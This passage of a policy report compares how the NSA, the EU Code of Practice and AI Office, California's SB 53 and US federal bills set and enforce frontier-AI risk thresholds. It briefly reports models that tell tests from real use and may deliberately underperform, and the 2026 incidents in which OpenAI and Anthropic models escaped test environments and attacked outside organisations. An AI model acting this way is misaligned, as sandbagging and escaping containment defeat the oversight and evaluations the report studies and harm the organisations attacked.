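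The administration has said little to defend the secrecy. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. This explains why publication is not automatic, but not why the government is withholding this document.

The reasons to classify the benchmark are stronger. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models on them, and higher scores would no longer show greater ability. The tasks might also reveal attack methods or software flaws that the agency wants to keep from other governments. The threshold could be sensitive too, because a company that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But the order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from such tuning. None of these is a strong reason to classify the rules on confidentiality,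 access logs and the choice of partners.

The coalition largely observes this distinction in its request. The signatories want the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that national security and transparency were compatible. On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

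A classified threshold is harder for companies to write, but they can still lobby to change it. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in 2026, anyone could compare the old and new versions and ask whether the company had lowered its standard. If the NSA relaxed its cyber threshold after developers complained, the public could not make that comparison. Some developers might know about the change, because officials can share assessments with them, but they would have little reason to object.

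The agencies could reduce this problem without publishing their tests. NNSA gave Anthropic usable indicators without revealing the secrets behind them, and Anthropic published the accuracy figures. The NSA could describe the kind of attacker and target behind its threshold, report how many models had crossed it, and announce when it changed the level. Outsiders still could not rerun the benchmark, but they could see whether the government had changed the threshold.

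## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Office's power to test

The European Union can order developers to hand over a model for testing and fine developers that refuse, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But it has not set its own capability thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and under a voluntary code of practice each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

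### How the Act and the Code fit together

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate their risks.

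The computing threshold determines which models carry these duties, not whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the European Commission raise the threshold or consider others based partly on capabilities.

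The Act has little detail on how to assess a risk, so the Code of Practice supplies it. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Developers can sign the Code or find another way to comply with the Act. Even for those who sign, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

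### Fixed duties and open thresholds

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The table shows how the Code divides each layer of a test.

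| Layer | Fixed by the Code | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The four risks above | Any further systemic risks it identifies |
| Threat model | The duty to write scenarios and use state-of-the-art risk modelling | The scenarios themselves |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, how much risk is acceptable, and the safety margin |
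| Test | Standards for rigour, elicitation, staff and outside evaluators | The tasks, the methods and the choice of evaluators |
| Decision rule | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The judgement that they are acceptable |

For the four listed risks, the Code requires a developer to define capability tiers and doesn't let it substitute another kind of criterion. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so it would not be enough by itself to meet the Code. A developer whose model has reached all of its tiers must write a higher one. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

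The developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm. No company had done this for its risk tolerance when Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks. But the required estimate can be in words, so a developer could report that an attack is "unlikely" and its impact "high" without saying how unlikely it must be for the risk to be acceptable.

The Code is far more exact about protecting models from theft than about preventing misuse. It requires a developer's security to take into account outside attackers comparable to a group of about ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It has no such profile for people who might misuse the model. The drafters were evidently able to write concrete standards, but they left the most important ones for misuse to the companies.

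CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making developers define their tiers beforehand, even if they choose the level of risk, because they then can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. This does constrain developers, but fairly loosely. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and has five business days after confirming it to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Office could have only about a week to read it before release. The developer can also revise its tiers between models, as long as it records how and why in a changelog.

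### A cyber risk from identification to release

Suppose a developer is preparing a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The Code requires the developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but the developer writes the scenarios. It might describe a criminal gang using the model to attack hospitals with ransomware, or a lone novice using it to attack small firms.

This choice affects the test, because the developer must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenario could. A test based on the novice could use simple prompts, while one based on the gang might need custom software and further training of the model. The Code also requires evaluators to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had become more likely to distinguish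 tests from real use, which makes deliberate underperformance a practical concern.

The developer's own team runs the evaluations. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of them, which is longer than AISI's first two tiers of testing would usually take. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They cannot depend on the developer financially, but the developer chooses them. If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can continue without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

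Next, the developer compares the results with its tiers. If a tier begins at a 50% success rate on a simulated network attack, the developer might treat a model as having reached that tier at 30%, to allow for missed abilities or weak safeguards. The Code requires such a margin but does not specify its size. The developer must also explain in a report to the AI Office why its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable.

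If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. If it judges the risk acceptable, it can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The Office should receive the full report by the day of release. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim report explaining the decision.

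The Code also covers who makes these decisions inside the company. Executives responsible for research or products can manage the risk, but a different executive must monitor their work, and a board or similar body must oversee the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. A clear division makes it harder for a product team to approve its own model unchallenged, although everyone involved may still work for a company that wants to release it.

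### What the Code took from company frameworks

Three of the Code's four risks were already common in company frameworks. The closest match for the whole list is OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. But the Code presents its list as based on the AI Act and international approaches. Its wording on weapons, "lowering the barriers to entry", is also closer to Biden's 2023 executive order than to any company threshold described above. The drafters may have known OpenAI's list and still based their own on public sources.

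The Code's list was not simply a copy of what the leading companies were willing to test at the time, as its inclusion of harmful manipulation shows. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but the Commission kept manipulation on the list when it published the Code three months later. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold that September.

The tier structure owes more to the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already tied safeguards to a model's test results before the Code existed, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues noted in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024). The Code requires signatories to do the same, and uses the companies' word "framework" for the document signatories must write. One clause, which closely follows the voluntary Seoul Commitments, requires signatories to describe whether, and by what process, governments and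 other outsiders influence their decisions.

The Code adopted the structure of company policies but not any company's numbers. It also added duties that many developers had avoided, including a safety margin, regular reassessment and outside testing. METR (2025) then based its example framework primarily on the Code and only secondarily on common elements of company policies. A voluntary company practice had thus become part of an official text that companies could draw on for their next policies.

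### Evaluation standards from independent researchers

The Code's standards for testing have a clearer source outside the companies, a 2024 working paper for the research organisation RAND in which Paskov and colleagues proposed four criteria for a good evaluation. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test and not caused by a flawed method. External validity means that the result predicts behaviour outside the test well. Reproducibility means that others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Portability means that different organisations can run the test easily on their own computers.

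The Code requires the first three, and its definitions closely match the paper's. Paskov and colleagues had named the Code's working-group chairs among their intended readers, so the drafters may have taken the definitions directly from the paper. Both groups could also have used older definitions, since the paper cites earlier work for each. Either way, this part of the Code does not appear to come from a developer's framework.

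The Code does not separately require that tests be portable, meaning that they can run outside the company's own systems. A company can show that its results are reproducible by giving the AI Office its code and data, but this is only one of several options. If a test works only on the company's systems, the Office may have to trust the result or rebuild the test.

Paskov and colleagues also proposed a taskforce of vetted independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. They argued that rigid standards could do harm in a young field, because new ways of using models can quickly make a test misleading. The taskforce could sit within the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, which advises the AI Office, or within the Act's Advisory Forum. The Code did not create the taskforce. The Commission has since appointed the Scientific Panel, which could do much of the same work because its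 duties under the Act include developing evaluation methods. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel's members started on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the Code was published.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

The Code allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model", so that a developer doesn't waste time repeating every test for a model no more capable than one it has already assessed. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time.

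A model can become a reference in two ways. Either it went on the market before the safety chapter was published, or its developer completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. The Office must receive the report but does not have to agree with it. In both cases, the developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

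The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, its scores on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no change in the model's behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

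If a model meets these conditions, the developer does not need to have independent outsiders test it for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly report updates.

The choice of reference model can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company tests the new one. Suppose a developer's older model scored 40% on a cyber benchmark and a newer one scored 60%, and the developer judged both acceptable under its own tiers. A third model that scores 58% would need outside testing if the developer compared it with the 40% model, but could avoid it if the developer chose the 60% model. Skipping outside testing may be reasonable if the assessment of the 60% model was sound, but if the developer's tiers were too lenient, it could carry that mistake over to the third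 model.

Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. This is less of a problem for the newest releases, because the older models are generally weaker than today's leading ones. The AI Office can also challenge a bad comparison. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. People can presumably keep using the developer's model during that time.

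AISI and CAISI also compare new models with older ones, but mainly to decide how much more testing to do or to put their results in context. Under the Code, the developer makes the comparison, and a favourable result reduces outside scrutiny.

### Who drafted the Code

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, which took about nine months. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), separate working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The last three, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, produced the safety chapter. The chairs and vice-chairs say they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

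Developers also took part, and met the drafters separately from other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The European Commission describes the Code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process", and the chairs say they used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. These descriptions don't contradict the complaint, because everyone may have been able to comment while the companies had better opportunities to explain what they wanted.

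Meeting the developers separately also made sense, because they knew which tests were practical and would have to carry out the duties. But the same meetings would have let them argue for weaker duties, and without a full record of their requests it is difficult to tell technical advice from lobbying.

The changes between drafts provide mixed evidence. In the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs removed the key performance indicators that had accompanied the measures in the previous version. The indicators would have given the AI Office something more definite to check, so removing them left developers more discretion. The chairs said they aimed to simplify and clarify the text. They also made the reporting commitments more precise, which could help the Office question how developers use that discretion.

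The third draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version had ten. The smaller number is weak evidence that the code became less strict, because drafters can merge duties without weakening them. The final text still includes rules that companies might have preferred to avoid. For example, a developer must give outside evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for lighter treatment. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

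The largest concession to developers is probably letting them set their own tiers. Company frameworks and the Seoul Commitments already worked this way, so the chairs could have adopted the idea without any private lobbying. Most of these risks also had no accepted scientific threshold for the chairs to use. The chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

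### The AI Office's powers and resources

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for Yicai, lists the main powers. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model and require access to it. Article 93 covers corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market, and Article 101 covers fines.

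Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It does not provide for a routine test of every model before release. The Office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and in either case it can choose tests that the developer did not write.

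The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For the largest developers, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine.

Using these powers requires people who can test the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. If the chairs were right that the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers, that is roughly two to seven people per developer. The chairs had wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They also recommended faster recruitment and much higher pay for technical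 experts, as in Britain's AISI.

The Commission has tried to fill some of the gaps with outside expertise. Its contracts for risk models and tests could let the AI Office judge a company's tiers without relying on that company's evidence. The FAR.AI consortium's work on biological risk could be especially useful for this. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

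### Enforcing standards that developers wrote

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and their choices are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of these decisions, which would make companies' choices visible without dictating what they choose.

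Her criticism is strongest for the thresholds, but the AI Office does not have to accept whatever a developer writes. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Office could argue that a tier was too high to meet this requirement. To argue this convincingly, it would need evidence about where the tier should have been, and neither the Code nor the Act gives a figure.

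A taxonomy would help the Office compare companies and notice if one had chosen unusually lenient tiers. It would help less if all of them had. The public would learn less than the Office, because the Code only requires developers to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### The first requests and possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

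Two summer incidents have become the first major test of the rules. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The Code gives a signatory up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, so it could publish first and still meet the deadline.

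Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models.

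*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies in early December and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation yet. Its known inquiries have relied on information from the companies, so there is no public case in which it has replaced a developer's test with its own.

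The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies because both escapes happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code's signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and to use isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could use its powers over a model on the market but not over the internal tests in which these models escaped.

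## California's law and the US federal bills

California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it can't reject a framework for being too weak. Several bills in Congress would let licensed private verifiers or the government make that judgement. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, follows the experts' recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

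California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and implement a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", as the law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes the text. The law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be.

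California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, and a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

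A model that helped thousands of criminals steal $5 billion through separate small frauds would fall outside this definition, because no single incident would be large enough. The definition also doesn't quantify "material", so each developer decides how likely a catastrophe must be before a threshold applies.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can complete AISI's 32-step network attack, while another promises them only for models that can break into well-defended power grids. Both frameworks could comply with SB 53. If each developer then released, without the extra safeguards, a model that could complete AISI's attack but not break into such a grid, only the first would have broken its framework. The law therefore gives developers some reason to make weaker or vaguer promises.

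Outside standards only slightly limit developers' freedom to write their own thresholds and test methods. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, but developers help form that consensus. METR wrote that it did not believe its example framework, which draws partly on SB 53, reduced risks to acceptable levels.

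### Penalties and changes to a framework

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to follow the framework, failing to report a serious incident, and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a company of that size €15 million. The size of California's penalty probably matters less to a large developer than the publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

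In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model pursued harmful goals of its own. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court settling such a dispute would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

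A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's permission, and the state can't reject the justification. If a new model is about to cross a threshold, the developer can raise the threshold and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The justification still has some value because outsiders can examine the developer's reasons. When xAI dropped its specific thresholds in 2025, before the law took effect, nothing required it to explain why.

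The duty to explain changes also depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic can presumably change its scaling policy without triggering the 30-day rule, as long as the change does not affect its separate compliance framework for California. A promise in the better-known scaling policy may therefore have less legal force than one in the compliance framework, which few people read.

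### The case for "trust but verify"

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach. They argue that if governments act before they have enough evidence, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

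SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require outside audits, and California does not test models itself. According to CalMatters, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk. The state also receives incident reports, and the law protects whistleblowers. Officials could use this information to discover that a company had lied about a test, but they would find it much harder to show that an honest company had set its threshold too high.

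Singer and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will need to address AI that fully automates AI research. They see SB 53 as a first step that mainly produces evidence for later policies, so the fairest test of the law is whether governments tighten their rules as the evidence comes in.

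In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets the state officially recognise independent verification organisations, private bodies of experts that check AI systems against safety criteria. The law does not oblige any developer to use one, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out. A newer proposal, the Assure Act, would go further and extend the state's rules to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

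Some people involved in the Carnegie study have since moved to organizations it concerns. The study discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services. They moved after working on the study, so this is weak evidence that companies influenced its conclusions. But it does suggest that companies and governments recruit from the same small group of experts.

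### Other states' versions

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, adds annual independent third-party audits from 2028. Auditors can catch a company that ignores its framework before a whistleblower or an accident exposes it.

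In May 2026, Connecticut created a pilot programme under which the state can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. This gives government more control over the standards than anything in SB 53 does.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds a growing consensus around published safety frameworks and says that the state laws are inspiring federal proposals. This helps explain why most of the bills in Congress include such frameworks, which companies introduced in 2023. Legislators disagree about who should judge the frameworks' contents.

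### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. Under the July text, a large developer would still write its own framework, identify the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", and have 30 days to justify a material change.

The bill adds two checks that SB 53 does not require. The first is an annual audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer followed its framework. The second applies only to the very largest developers, and in it a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the framework was adequate. Kalkar and colleagues report that these assessments would take place every six months. A developer that followed a weak framework would pass the audit but could fail the assessment.

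The verifier would judge whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is more demanding than most company frameworks in one way, because it requires judging how likely a catastrophe is as well as how bad it would be.

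Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. Under this test, the risk could be acceptable if the model's expected benefits were $20 billion, but not if they were $2 billion. A company with many customers could therefore get approval for a model that would be considered too dangerous if a smaller rival released it. The definition also does not specify how to compare deaths with money.

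Several parties would write the rest of the standard. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, would decide whether they were adequate. The developer would still choose the thresholds in its framework, but a verifier could find them inadequate.

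Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill's rules on independence deal mainly with funding, staff and leadership, and they do not prevent a verifier from using tests that a developer designed. A verifier with no financial ties to Anthropic could propose Anthropic's uplift trial as its method for assessing biological risk. This might be sensible if no better test existed, but Anthropic would then have written part of the test the government used to judge it.

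The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but the incentive may be weak for catastrophic risks, because a lenient verifier could go years without a disaster exposing its mistake.

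Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes verification organisations, likewise argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops. Their argument is persuasive for the tests, since AISI's cyber ranges became too easy within months, but less so for the level of acceptable risk, which does not become outdated just because models improve.

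Kalkar and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that many of the state and federal bills acknowledge that standards for assessing AI systems, or the verifiers themselves, do not exist yet. They also warn that developers currently control who tests their models, what the testers can see and often what they can publish. They argue that industry could capture the verifiers unless the law separates the people who pay for evaluations from the people who do them. They would let regulators decide which risks need government intervention.

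### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The bill's sponsors changed it several times in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that a draft released in June defined catastrophic risk without requiring the deaths or damage to come from one incident. The July bill does require this, so it no longer covers harm that builds up through many smaller events. But it also added deceptive behaviour by a model to the incidents that developers must report.

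The largest dispute was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development in general, while the July bill limited this to three functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, still objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the market for verifiers would take years to develop. It also complained that developers could still decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat.

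Trahan has since revised the bill again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that her new version does not override stronger state laws and lets the government block dangerous models. The new version still contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July bill as pending in the House.

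The changes to preemption went against what many large companies wanted, but the single-incident rule narrowed those companies' duties. This mix looks more like the result of negotiation than of industry control.

### Bills that give the government the decision

By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

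| Bill | Who would test models | Government's role before release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Trahan's revised version, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff's bill, announced on 3 December |
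| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Discussion draft of 2 December |

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the company release it unless the government intervened. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute with clear approval criteria could also make the process more predictable than it is under the unpublished framework of Executive Order 14409.

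Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in the September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). That month, Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar commitment to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings soon threatened the evaluators' independence. Legislation could settle such disputes by giving evaluators a right to publish or to report directly to the government.

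The executive branch has not waited for Congress to require outside audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If auditors start before Congress or the Commerce Department has written a standard, they will probably have to rely on the developer's framework or their own judgement.

The SAFE AI Act would leave developers the least control. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

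Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, complained that companies "write their own rules" while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, emphasised clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had urged the Senate to adopt the same basic arrangement, with the government, "not AI companies", setting binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the coalition's letter.

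The draft would give CAISI the power to make companies "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and follow them. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But if companies specify the limits, CAISI would need its own view of what rate of growth is safe, or it might approve whatever limit a company proposed.

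Expertise is a practical obstacle to the whole bill, because the government would need evaluators who could work inside every major company and standards for them to apply. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months. That would give officials time to prepare, but the rules could be several model generations out of date by then. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

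None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills expire then, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's blueprint

Developers have also proposed laws that would govern them. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft contained policies Anthropic had publicly supported since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

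Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would have to prove this in court, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

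Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as SB 53, $1 billion and 50 people. In SB 53 they define the kind of harm that a developer's framework has to address, while in Anthropic's draft they define what the government would have to prove before it could stop a release. That proof would be difficult for many biological risks. A group that used a model to plan an attack might need months to obtain materials, so officials could have good evidence of danger without being able to show that the harm was imminent.

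The draft would rely on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but do not need a licence. A licensing requirement would let the government reject an evaluator with poor methods before that evaluator assessed anything. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act also lets a company pay its auditor. Under the draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

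Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had an interest in the question because the government had used export controls to force two of its models off the market in June. A company in that position would benefit from a high bar for government action, but it would also have a legitimate reason to want published conditions and a court hearing.

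Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

OpenAI's June 2026 federal blueprint would give the government a larger role in testing models, but not in deciding whether to release them. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a company could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's staff and tools. If several companies finished models in the same month, some models might be released before CAISI finished testing them.

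### Limiting capability by perplexity

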